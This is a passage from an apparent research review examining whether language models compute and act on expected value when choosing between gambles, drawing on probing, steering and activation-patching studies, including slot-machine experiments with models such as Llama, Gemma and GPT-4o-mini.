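A length such as 110 cm is also the product of a number and a unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, then tested which simple formulas best predicted the models' preferences.

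When Qwen3-4B compared metric lengths, the true ratio of the two lengths explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, but only 2% when the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82% overall and 76% for the close pairs. When the parts of the hidden state that carried the differences in number and unit were replaced with those from other prompts, the answers followed these changes more reliably than changes to the full lengths. The model therefore seems to add up separate cues more than it converts both lengths to a common unit, though the tests don't rule out other mechanisms.

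Such crude cues would not help a model choose between a gamble and a sure sum. A worthwhile gamble always has the larger payoff and the lower probability, so a model that used only those two facts would make the same choice every time. It would need finer cues, such as whether the prize is more than twice the sure sum. Even $50 against $40 would count as a close pair in this study.

One of Cacioli's tasks is much nearer to a choice between gambles. The model has to say, for example, whether 47% of 89 or 38% of 112 is larger, "without calculating exactly". The products are 41.83 and 42.56. Llama-3-8B was right 58% of the time and Mistral-7B 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither model did clearly better when the products were further apart, although a model with a rough estimate of each would be expected to. The ban on exact calculation may have lowered the scores. The answer format may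 have too, since Mistral scored only 50% when it had to pick the larger of two plain numbers by letter.

### The errors that shortcuts leave

A model's mistakes can reveal which shortcut it uses. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models add numbers by looking only one digit ahead for a carry, and that they fail exactly where one digit isn't enough. Shortcuts for choosing between gambles should also produce recognisable errors. Each shortcut in the table gets the first comparison right.

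| Shortcut | 37% of $83 or a sure $31 | Where errors would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble if the chance is at least 50% | Takes the $31, correctly | Unlikely big prizes and likely small ones, even when the EVs are far apart |
| Gamble if the prize is at least twice the sure sum | Gambles | Very unlikely prizes, and likely ones such as 90% of $60 against $40 |
| Round the chance to the nearest 10%, then multiply | Gets $33.20 and gambles | Close pairs, with too many gambles at 37% and too few at 43% |
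| Recall familiar products, otherwise guess | Guesses | Unfamiliar numbers, even when the EVs are far apart |
| Estimate the product with a random error | Close to a coin flip | Close pairs, in both directions |

The 50% rule gets both comparisons right, so changing the sure sum is more informative. If a model's estimate of a gamble's EV had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3%, the model would choose wrongly about 38% of the time when the sure sum is $31, but almost never when it is $15. A model that relies on familiar products would still have to guess when the sure sum is $15.

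### What an instruction can add

An instruction to maximise expected value could help a model that has worked out the right quantity but doesn't use it. Yuchi and colleagues found this problem when they asked seven open-weight models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. A probe could pick the larger number from the models' hidden states at least 93% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. Putting more worked examples in the prompt improved their answers, so changing the prompt can close some of the gap.

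A prompt can also improve the model's arithmetic. Llama-3.2-1B got 21% of Naganna and colleagues' multiplications right when they were written as plain arithmetic and 73% when they were written as Python code. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 75% and 97%. When the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from a successful run into a failed one, they corrected 80–85% of the failed multiplications. They conclude that the failures come from the state of these neurons and not from a different circuit. The copied activations may simply have carried the answer, but the format affected accuracy either way. An EV instruction might have a similar effect if it led the model to treat a gamble as an arithmetic problem. The EV difference would then influence the model's choices more, partly because the model estimated it more accurately.

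The instruction has a limited effect if the estimate doesn't improve. Even if it makes the model with a 3% error ignore everything except its estimate of EV, the model will still get the $31 comparison wrong 38% of the time. Bai and colleagues had to change how they trained their network before it could multiply. An instruction can only help a model use what it has already learned, unless the model is also allowed to write out the steps.

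The instruction could even make some choices worse, if it led a model to multiply badly instead of using a rule of thumb that happened to work. Balter and colleagues found that training models to favour a particular multiplication method lowered their accuracy. In kosti's informal test, *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, several models told to maximise expected winnings and answer with only a letter chose as if they had badly misjudged the probability, though they estimated it well when asked directly.

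Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger models make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-4.1 got 94% of Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons right. Redwood Research tested models up to GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, but its 43 benchmarks also cover coding, general knowledge and tool use, so they don't isolate a single multiplication. If the newest models can work out 37% of $83 in one pass, testing the limits of an EV instruction will require larger numbers or gambles with several possible prizes.

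## Whether the values a model holds for its options decide its choice

A model can hold the information that one option is better and still pick the other. If this happens with gambles, an instruction to maximise expected value (EV) may not need to make the model calculate anything new. It could work by giving a value the model already holds more weight in the choice. The most detailed evidence that models choose against the information they hold comes from tasks where they cross a grid or shop online. Those tasks state no probabilities, and the researchers didn't add an EV instruction to them.

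### The right value and the wrong action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as agents that act, see the result and act again. In the first task, the model moves one square at a time on a 5 × 5 grid and has 24 steps to reach a goal. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists every free square and obstacle it has found so far. In the second task, WebShop, the model searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a request, such as a quad-core media player for under $340. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well its purchase matches the request.

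The models often did badly. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 12.6% of the 1,400 maps, and in 81% of its attempts it got into a loop, alternating between the same two actions. To find out whether the models lacked the relevant information or failed to use it, the researchers had to define how good each action was. In the grid they used distance:

value of a move = −(shortest distance to the goal after the move)

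They measured the distance on the map the model had uncovered so far and treated unseen squares as free. A move that leaves three steps to go has a value of −3, which is better than −5. In the shop they used an average:

value of a click = average final reward if the model clicks on that product and then carries on as usual

They estimated this average from 40 simulated continuations for each product. If 10 end with a reward of 1 and 30 with a reward of 0, the click has a value of 0.25. This is a real expected value, but it depends on the model's later mistakes, so clicking on the perfect product has a low value if the model rarely goes on to buy it.

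The researchers then trained linear probes on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The grid probe predicted the values of all four moves from the last token's hidden state. The shop probe predicted which of two products had the higher click value from the difference between the hidden states at their identifiers. The researchers compared the grid probe with Manhattan distance, which counts the squares across and up to the goal and ignores obstacles. They compared the shop probe with TF-IDF, which ranks products by the words they share with the request, giving rare words more weight. The grid probe still did well where an obstacle forced a detour and Manhattan distance gave the wrong answer.

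The table shows how often the probe and the model picked the better action.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
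| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

In 34.2–58.3% of grid states and 39.8–43.9% of shopping states, the probe ranked the actions correctly but the model chose wrongly. The shopping figures probably overstate how often this happens in an ordinary shopping trip, because the researchers kept only pages where the model's choices were inconsistent, meaning it clicked on at least two different products when sampled repeatedly.

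The grid prompt tells the model to reach the target "in as few executed steps as possible", but the model still often picks a worse move when a probe can find the best one. An instruction to maximise expected value could fail in the same way. However, every grid prompt included the instruction to minimise steps, so the results don't show whether the model would have picked worse moves more often without it.

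### Why moving the readout didn't move the choice

If the model uses the value that the probe finds, changing that value should change the choice. Luo and colleagues first tried pushing the hidden state along the probe's own direction, which had little effect.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has only two numbers, v + n and n, where v is the value of an action and n is something irrelevant, such as the length of the page. A probe can recover v by subtracting the second number from the first. The smallest edit that raises the probe's readout by 1 adds ½ to the first number and subtracts ½ from the second. But when the value itself rises by 1, the first number rises by 1 and the second stays the same. If a later layer responds to the sum of the two numbers, the change in value affects it but the probe's edit doesn't.

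The researchers therefore learned what real changes look like, with a method they call Natural Value Transport. In the grid, they ran each prompt twice, with one square marked as free in one version and as an obstacle in the other. In the shop, they compared two products on the same page. For each comparison i, they recorded the difference in value Δvᵢ and the difference in hidden states Δhᵢ, and then fitted a matrix B:

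B = the matrix that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

edit = B × (desired change in value)

The first term fits B to predict the change in the hidden state from the change in value. The weights wᵢ stop pages with many products from dominating, and λ penalises large entries in B, which limits overfitting. For the grid, Δvᵢ is the change in the four distances that the probe decodes.

The researchers increased the strength of each edit and measured the log-odds of the action the probe favoured against the alternative. Natural Value Transport raised these log-odds fairly consistently, mainly in later layers. An equally large edit along the probe's direction also raised them at some layers, but not reliably across tasks. Random directions and a scrambled version of the map didn't reproduce the pattern.

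Finally, as the models acted, the researchers used the probe to pick the better action and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it.

| Model | Grid success | Shopping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The largest gain in the shop, from 0.358 to 0.452, was measured over 454 episodes. The edits changed Qwen2.5-32B's choice in 55% of the decisions they targeted. The grid results are harder to interpret, because the researchers also replaced illegal moves with the probe's best legal move, and because almost any disturbance might help a model out of a loop.

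It is unclear whether the models use the value itself. Marking a square as an obstacle changes the value of a move, but it also changes the map and the move the model is about to make. B captures everything that changes along with value, so an edit in a late layer could push the model directly towards "right" or "up". The study gives good evidence that value is readable and that edits associated with value can change the model's choices, but weaker evidence that the value the probe reads normally drives those choices.

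### Words against hidden states

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured a similar gap in GPT-OSS-20B on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

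The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. But the probe located the agent less accurately after the reasoning, in 13% of cases instead of 35%. Reasoning seems to have brought the actions closer to the model's values without making its representation of the grid more accurate. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, though, because the researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The values fitted before reasoning also predicted only 29% of new actions, and guessing randomly among the four options would get 25%.

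The same researchers tried to change the model's choice in two ways. First, they added a sentence to its reasoning stating that its second-favourite action was correct. This changed the model's preferred action every time if it had given the action it would eventually take a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in fewer than 10% of cases. Second, they added a direction associated with a particular action to the hidden states of the last few reasoning tokens. This produced the intended action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random direction did.

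The added sentence easily changed the model's choices, which is encouraging for an instruction to maximise expected value. But that sentence named the supposedly correct action, so the result shows that the model will accept an answer it is given. Applying an objective to a new pair of gambles is much harder.

### Points against pain and pleasure

Other information in a prompt can also outweigh the stated objective. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3. They said that it would receive that many points and that its goal was to maximise points. In some prompts they added that choosing 3 would cause it pain, or that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. They described the intensity with a number from 1 to 10 or with words such as "mild" and "intense".

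| Added consequence | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

The model followed the objective perfectly until the researchers added pain. Then it gave up the extra point almost every time, even when the pain was only 1 out of 10. The last two rows are odd if the model was weighing an amount of pleasure against a point, because switching from numbers to words almost completely reversed its choice.

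Probes perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the earliest layers, and predicted the stated intensity fairly well. However, Bianco and Shiller trained and scored the probes on the same prompts. These had only a few dozen distinct versions, and each hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe could fit them closely by chance. The prompts' wording alone also revealed much of what the probes predicted. If we accept the intensity result, the model represented the intensity of pain, but that intensity made almost no difference to which number it chose.

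The evidence that the model used the difference between pain and pleasure is weak. The researchers edited the hidden state at layer 15 by adding the average pleasure state minus the average pain state, and only very large edits had an effect. The largest edits moved the model's preference for 2 over 3 from about 78% to 90% in one direction and to 42% in the other. Replacing the hidden state with the average pain or pleasure state changed nothing.

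The design may explain much of this. Pain makes 3 less attractive and pleasure makes 2 more attractive, so both push the model towards 2. Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever the two share, which could include most of that push. The researchers also looked at only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the choice might depend on the distinction in later layers.

### Which tasks a model prefers

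The clearest case of a model both representing a value and using it comes from preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and let them choose which to complete. They calculated a utility for each task from many such choices, then trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the model's hidden state after it had read the task alone. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

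They then added the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% with the most negative edit to about 99% with the most positive. A random direction had no effect. The same method didn't work on Qwen, so the evidence shows only that Qwen represents the preference.

An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that steering changed Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model was already undecided. That report's probe came from layer 31. Gilg and colleagues tried several layers and chose to steer at layer 23. They found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, although the probe generalised best at layer 32. Steering can therefore be weak at the layer where a value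 is easiest to read, so the weak steering results in the grid, the shop and the pain game don't prove that those models ignore the values in question.

These preferences depend on the model's choices in a way that Luo and colleagues' action values don't. The distance to the goal is a fact about the grid, and the model's choice can conflict with it. Gilg and colleagues calculated their utilities from the model's own choices, so the utilities already include the effect of whatever influenced those choices and can't show the same kind of gap between value and choice.

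Adding "You adore cheese" to the prompt made the model more likely to choose tasks about cheese and raised the probe's scores for those tasks. Across prompts of this kind, the correlation between the two changes was about 0.95. The earlier report points out that one could reasonably have expected such prompts to change the behaviour but not the internal valuation.

This suggests another way for an EV instruction to work. Suppose the model gives each gamble an overall appeal that depends a little on EV and a lot on the chance of winning nothing. The instruction could make the appeal depend more on EV, while the choice still follows the appeal. Or the appeal could stay the same while the choice starts to follow a separate EV signal. Both are changes of weights that would raise b₁, the effect of the EV difference on the choice. But they happen at different points in the network, and only the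 second closes a gap between the values the model holds and the choice it makes.

### Risk and fear

Zhu and colleagues' risk direction for Gemma-2-9B also starts from the model's own choices, each between the last gamble it chose and a new one. If π is the strength of its preference for a gamble, the method assumes that

chance of choosing the new gamble = π(new) / (π(new) + π(old))

If the model's preference for one gamble, π, is three times its preference for the rival, it chooses that gamble 75% of the time. Over thousands of steps, each gamble wins in proportion to its π. Zhu and colleagues then matched π to hidden states from a different prompt, which asked the model to describe the gamble's appeal in one word.

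The resulting vector changed the model's choices, so it meets the test for use as well as representation. It worked best on choices at layer 39 of 42, very close to the output, where an edit may act on the answer without changing how the model evaluates the gamble. The risky option is "A" in the researchers' sample question, so swapping the letters would help check whether the vector just favours one letter. The vector also changed how risky the model rated everyday acts, such as cheating in an exam, so a preference for one letter is less likely to explain everything. It worked best on those ratings at layer 8.

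Adding a risk direction comes closest to changing the threshold. Experiments with emotions compare this kind of steering with prompting more directly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B towards fear or anger, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding an emotion vector to the model's hidden states. They had it choose between sure sums and gambles with a single prize, then estimated a threshold b and a weight τ on the EV difference, which correspond to b₀ and b₁.

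With written reasoning on and no emotion prompt or vector, the model gambled almost exactly when the gamble had the higher EV, although nobody had told it to maximise anything. With a fear prompt, it almost never gambled at any EV difference tested. An anger prompt made it accept some gambles with the lower EV. The emotion vectors had smaller effects, and with them the model still gambled more as the EV difference grew.

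The vectors' effect therefore looks more like a change of threshold than a change in the weight on EV. The fear prompt might have removed that weight, but a very large change of threshold would look the same, so one can't estimate the weight when the model never gambles. For example, with τ at 0.5 per dollar and b at −20, the model would take a gamble worth $20 more than the sure sum only about 0.005% of the time.

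Tak and colleagues also fitted a more detailed formula, in which the model gambles on a prize G against a sure sum S when

w(p) × G^ρ > S^ρ, with w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α, β and ρ are all 1, this is the EV rule. Without emotion, the model came close to this rule. Fear lowered ρ, so extra dollars counted for less, and it also lowered the weight on many probabilities. But for gambles with one prize, halving ρ favours the same options as doubling β, as with the square-root chooser and the one who squares probabilities. The fits therefore can't show whether fear changes how the model weighs money or how it weighs probabilities.

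The researchers didn't probe for EV, so the study has no direct evidence about how the model represents it. The neutral model's choices show that it uses some information about EV. To illustrate the fear prompt, the paper gives reasoning in which the model notes that the gamble has the higher EV but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. In that example, the prompt stops the stated EV from deciding the choice. If a prompt can do that, an instruction to maximise EV might reverse the effect. It would change little in the neutral model, which already follows EV.

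### Does the probe work out the value itself?

The case for a change of weights assumes that the model already holds values for its options before it reads the instruction. A successful probe may not show this. If the model stores the logarithms of the probability, the prize and the sure amount but never combines them, a linear probe can learn to combine them and pick the better option. The probe would then be making the comparison, and an EV instruction that led the model to make it would be adding a new computation.

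The shop results are quite vulnerable to this objection. A product's hidden state may include its price and whether it matches the request, because the model has just read about both. The probe learned how to weigh such features from the rewards in simulated purchases, which the model never saw. The improvement in shopping reward doesn't answer the objection, since any classifier that is right about 80% of the time could raise it if there were a reliable way for the classifier to influence the model's choice.

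The grid results are harder to explain this way. Suppose the goal is one square across and one square up. There are two shortest routes, each passing through a different neighbouring square.

| First square | Second square | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | 2 |
| Obstacle | Free | 2 |
| Free | Obstacle | 2 |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | 6, if the model starts away from the edge and the other squares are free |

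A weighted sum of the two squares can't produce this pattern, because neither obstacle matters without the other. Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict every square's distance to the goal from a single hidden state, and it did much better than Manhattan distance on squares where an obstacle forced a detour. So the model has probably done at least some of the distance calculation. But Manhattan distance is a weak baseline on those squares. A linear probe trained directly on the map would be a stronger one, because on such a small grid, adding a penalty for each nearby obstacle might often give the right ranking.

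Gilg and colleagues answer the objection better because they trained their probe before changing the prompt. Normally the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, the same probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The probe's weights hadn't changed, so the reversal must have come from the hidden states. A probe trained on a separate text-reading model still scored the harmless tasks higher, by 1.01 points. That comparison isn't perfect, since the second probe reversed its scores for true and false statements when the prompt included an instruction to lie. Some of what looks like the model's valuation may therefore be a description of the text.

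This makes it plausible that the instruction changes how much weight EV gets in the choice, but doesn't establish it. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap with plain numbers, where probes identified the larger number much more often than the models' answers did. Multiplying a probability by a payoff is harder, and a model may store both without their product. If the instruction changes only the weights, a probe trained without it should read EV about as well when it is present, but editing the model's representation of EV should then affect the choice more. Gambles with two prizes would be a better test than gambles with one, because a probe can't find their EV just by adding stored logarithms.

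## Slot-machine experiments that measured prompts, bets and internal states together

Lee and colleagues' study of simulated gambling comes closest to tracing the effect of an instruction to maximise expected value from the prompt to the model's hidden states. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2026, they varied the prompt, recorded thousands of games and, for two open models, read and edited the hidden states behind the bets.

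### A game in which every bet loses on average

The model starts with $100 and chooses in each round whether to bet or stop. A bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so each dollar bet returns an average of $0.90 (0.3 × $3). Stopping immediately therefore has the highest expected value.

In half the games every bet is $10, and in the other half the model chooses how much to bet. The base prompt gives the balance and recent results. Any combination of five modules can be added to it: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the threefold payout, and the 30% win rate. This makes 32 prompts. Each of six models played 50 games with every combination of prompt and betting rule, or 3,200 games per model.

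| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with its own stakes | Bet at least once with its own stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 99.8% |

Bankruptcy is the study's main measure of risk, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model maximises expected value. Gemma rarely went bankrupt, yet it placed a bet with negative expected value in almost every game. With $10 bets, a model has to lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and most models stopped long before that.

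A different experiment with Llama shows how the bankruptcies happen. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when it had to bet $70 each time, 5% when it chose a bet of up to $70 once and kept it, and 85% when it could choose a new bet every round. Its average bet in that last condition was only $31, but it went bankrupt by betting repeatedly, for about 16 rounds on average. A prompt therefore has many chances to influence each game, and a small effect on each decision can add up. If its money lasts, a model that continues 98% of the time is still playing after 15 rounds in 74% of games, compared with 46% for a model that continues 95% of the time.

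### Asking for reward

The module "Maximize your reward" mentions neither probabilities nor expected value. Lee and colleagues tested it in the slot machine and an investment game. In the open models' version of the investment game, the model can take a 10% chance of 9 times its stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, a 50% chance of 1.8 times, or its stake back, which ends the game. The first three options all lose 10% on average, so the choice between them shows how much risk a model takes, not how well it maximises expected value.

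The reward module made little difference in the investment game. Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash together went bankrupt in 34.2% of games with the base prompt and 38.5% with the reward module. With 800 games per prompt, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Telling the models to set themselves a target raised the bankruptcy rate much more, to 52.8%.

In the slot machine, the reward module increased risk. Across Llama and Gemma, it raised the average stake by about 5.6% of the balance (95% interval 4.2% to 6.9%). It was also associated with more bankruptcies, though two models are too few to estimate that effect well. A model that took "reward" to mean expected reward, and knew the odds, would have bet less. The result better fits the reading in which the instruction encourages the model to go for a large win. "Maximize your reward" is therefore a bad substitute for an expected-value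 instruction in an experiment.

The target module also made all six models more likely to use phrases typical of problem gamblers, such as claims that a win was due. The increase ranged from 3 to 42 percentage points, excluding phrases the prompt itself could have suggested. The bets changed too, so the effect wasn't limited to wording. However, the counts are per game, and the target module tends to make games longer, which gives a model more opportunities to use such a phrase.

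### Stating the odds

The models still went bankrupt when the prompt gave both the win rate and the payout, which is all the information needed to calculate expected value. When the models chose their own stakes, Llama lost everything in 79.0% of games with both figures, compared with 70.1% of games with one or neither. For Claude-3.5-Haiku, the rates were 32.2% and 16.6%.

Stating the odds probably didn't cause the increase. Prompts with both figures contain more modules on average, and bankruptcy rises with the number of modules. Lee and colleagues therefore compared prompts with the same number of modules, pooling results from GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.5-Haiku, Llama and Gemma.

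| Number of modules | Both odds modules | One or neither |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 42.0% | 46.8% |

Now the odds seem to help, but this comparison also has a problem. Only one two-module prompt contains both odds modules, so it can't include the target or reward module, both of which raise risk. Seven of the nine other two-module prompts include at least one of those, so the lower rate may come from leaving them out rather than from giving the odds.

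It is also unclear what the models knew without the odds modules. The base prompt printed in the 2025 version of the paper already gives the win rate and payout, but the one in the 2026 version gives neither. If the 2025 text is accurate, the modules only repeated those figures. Either way, many games ended in bankruptcy with both figures in the prompt. The models may not have calculated the expected value, or they may have calculated it and bet anyway.

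### Giving the model the answer

The third prompt, which Lee and colleagues call the rationality instruction, removes the need to calculate by stating that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value. They tested it on five models, with 100 games per condition. The models either bet a fixed $70 or chose their own stake up to $70. The table shows how often they went bankrupt.

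| Model | Fixed stakes, without → with instruction | Own stakes, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% → 7% | 82% → 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12% → 0% | 32% → 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% → 1% | 15% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The instruction clearly changed decisions. When the models chose their own stakes, bankruptcies almost disappeared in Gemini and Gemma and fell by more than a third in Llama. This is good evidence that a sentence about expected value can change a model's choices as well as its wording, at least when the sentence also names the best action.

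But it is mainly a test of compliance. A prompt that advised the model to stop might work equally well, and Lee and colleagues didn't report such a control. The results also can't separate a change of threshold from a change of weights, because every bet in the game has the same negative EV per dollar. A model that became generally reluctant to gamble would look just like one that had started to follow EV. With a fourfold payout, each dollar would return $1.20 on average, so a model that followed EV would bet more than a reluctant one.

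Llama's remaining bankruptcies are perhaps more informative than the improvement. A model can't go bankrupt without betting, so Llama bet against the stated best action in at least 47 of 100 games. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, since the prompt already gave the conclusion. Llama may not have connected "stopping at once" with the option it was offered, or the running record of wins and losses may have influenced it more. A model that is told to maximise EV but left to calculate it has to get the arithmetic right and then still act on the result.

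Llama seems to respond to some kinds of text much more than others. In another experiment, the prompt included an example of either cautious or escalating play. When Llama chose its own stakes, it went bankrupt in 81.5% of games after the cautious example and 82.0% after the escalating one. Gemini's bankruptcy rate was 21% after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one, but a bookkeeping error in both examples made the escalating play look somewhat more profitable than it was.

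Newer models might make far fewer errors for an instruction to maximise expected value (EV) to correct. In Marks and Vollberg's coin-flip test, GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles with the lower EV, while the newer GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 took hardly any. But a single coin flip is simpler than a long game with a history of losses, so this result doesn't establish that the newer models would stop playing the slot machine at once.

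### Predicting the next bet from hidden states

Lee and colleagues also recorded Llama's and Gemma's hidden states just before each decision. They converted the state at layer 22 into sparse-autoencoder features, picked the 200 most predictive and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the stake as a share of the balance. Because that share changes with the balance and the round number, they first removed the part those two numbers could predict. They scored the predictions by R² on games not used for fitting.

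An R² of 0 means the readout predicts no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. In the slot machine, R² was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.109 for Llama. It was only 0.051 and 0.036 for predicting whether the model would stake at least half its balance. The hidden states contain some information about the coming bet, but these readouts leave most of the variation unexplained.

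Much of that information may just reflect the state of the game. For Gemma, a record of the game predicted the stake with an R² of 0.140, and adding the features raised it to 0.205. Adding the features to a fuller record of 65 quantities raised R² by 0.044 when the researchers tested on new games, but by only 0.0024 when they also avoided splitting rounds with the same game state between training and test data. Adding the raw hidden states instead raised it by 0.059 in both tests.

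Each of these readouts predicts what the model is about to do, not EV. The win rate and payout never change, so the EV of a dollar staked is constant and a probe couldn't learn to track it. The readouts also don't seem to find one general quantity that the model uses in every gamble. The researchers repeated the analysis for the investment game and for a third game with a prize wheel. In Llama, at most 28 of the 200 features selected for one game were also selected for another. The overlap was much larger in Gemma, at 112 to 135 features.

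The reward module appeared to make some bets easier to predict. With it, the R² for stakes of at least half the balance rose from 0.008 to 0.073 in Gemma, and the R² for stake size rose from 0.069 to 0.093 in Llama. But the module also changes how the games go, and when the researchers compared rounds with similar balances, the increase was small in Llama and inconsistent in Gemma. The target module's effect was more robust. For middling balances, it raised the R² for stake size from 0.044 to 0.191 in Gemma and from 0.113 to 0.160 in Llama.

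Even the robust increase in R² is hard to interpret, because R² measures the readout's error relative to how much the bets vary. If the model used to bet between $5 and $15 and a prompt makes it sometimes bet $5 and sometimes $80, R² can rise without any change in how the model represents risk.

### Copying a prompt's effect at one layer

Activation patching is a better way to find where in a model a prompt has its effect. Lee and colleagues used it for the target module in Gemma, which made a large difference to behaviour. Gemma staked an average of 21.6% of its balance with the module and 5.1% without it, and the share of decisions in which it stopped was 6% with the module and 64% without it.

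They copied the output of layer 22 from the first prompt into the second. The average stake was 6.8% when they copied it at only the last token, 7.9% at all the tokens in the text the prompts shared, and 8.1% at every position. None of these differed reliably from the 5.1% without copying, and all were far below 21.6%.

The result rules out the idea that the state at layer 22 carries the whole effect of the prompt. The target module must still work through hidden states, because a prompt has no other way to affect the answer. Copying the state at layer 22 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and any words the model then writes can still draw on those layers. The shorter prompt also has no tokens for the target sentence, so later layers can't attend to it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that copying a single layer can understate an instruction's effect.

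The experiment concerned the target module, and the researchers didn't report the same test for the reward module or the rationality instruction.

### A direction that moves the stake

Lee and colleagues had more success when they edited several layers at once. They ranked rounds by how much the model bet, adjusted for its balance and the round number. For each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state in the lowest quarter of rounds from the average in the highest quarter to get a direction. They computed these directions only from games without the target module, and excluded the games they later used for testing.

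They added this direction to six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in Llama. One unit of dose was 3% of the typical size of a hidden state, which is a fairly small change.

They also removed the direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lay along it. For comparison, they did the same with the direction from the sparse-feature readout and with one that tracks the balance. The table gives the change in the average stake, in percentage points of the balance.

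| Direction | Gemma, per unit of dose | Gemma, when removed | Llama, when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the model's bets | +4.6 | −3.7 | −5.2 |
| Sparse-feature readout | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Balance | +0.7 | +4.6 | −0.6 |

Only the direction built from bets both raised Gemma's stakes more than random directions did when added and lowered them when removed. Removing it cut Gemma's average stake from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding it to Llama also raised the stakes at the strongest dose, but the researchers compared it with only five random directions. Strong doses often produced replies without a readable bet, and for Llama the researchers accepted doses at which as few as half the replies had one.

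The removal results are especially useful because deleting something already in the hidden state changed the bets. Adding a direction, by contrast, can create behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. By the standard that a model represents and uses a quantity if altering it changes the choice as predicted, these models both represent and use a tendency to bet more.

The readout direction seems to have failed because it was derived from sparse features, not because readouts in general don't work. When the researchers predicted the same bets from raw hidden states instead, the resulting direction did move Gemma's stakes, from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. However, they didn't compare that direction with random ones.

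A good direction for reading can also be a bad one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this with truthfulness and sentiment in three models, including the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. They compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

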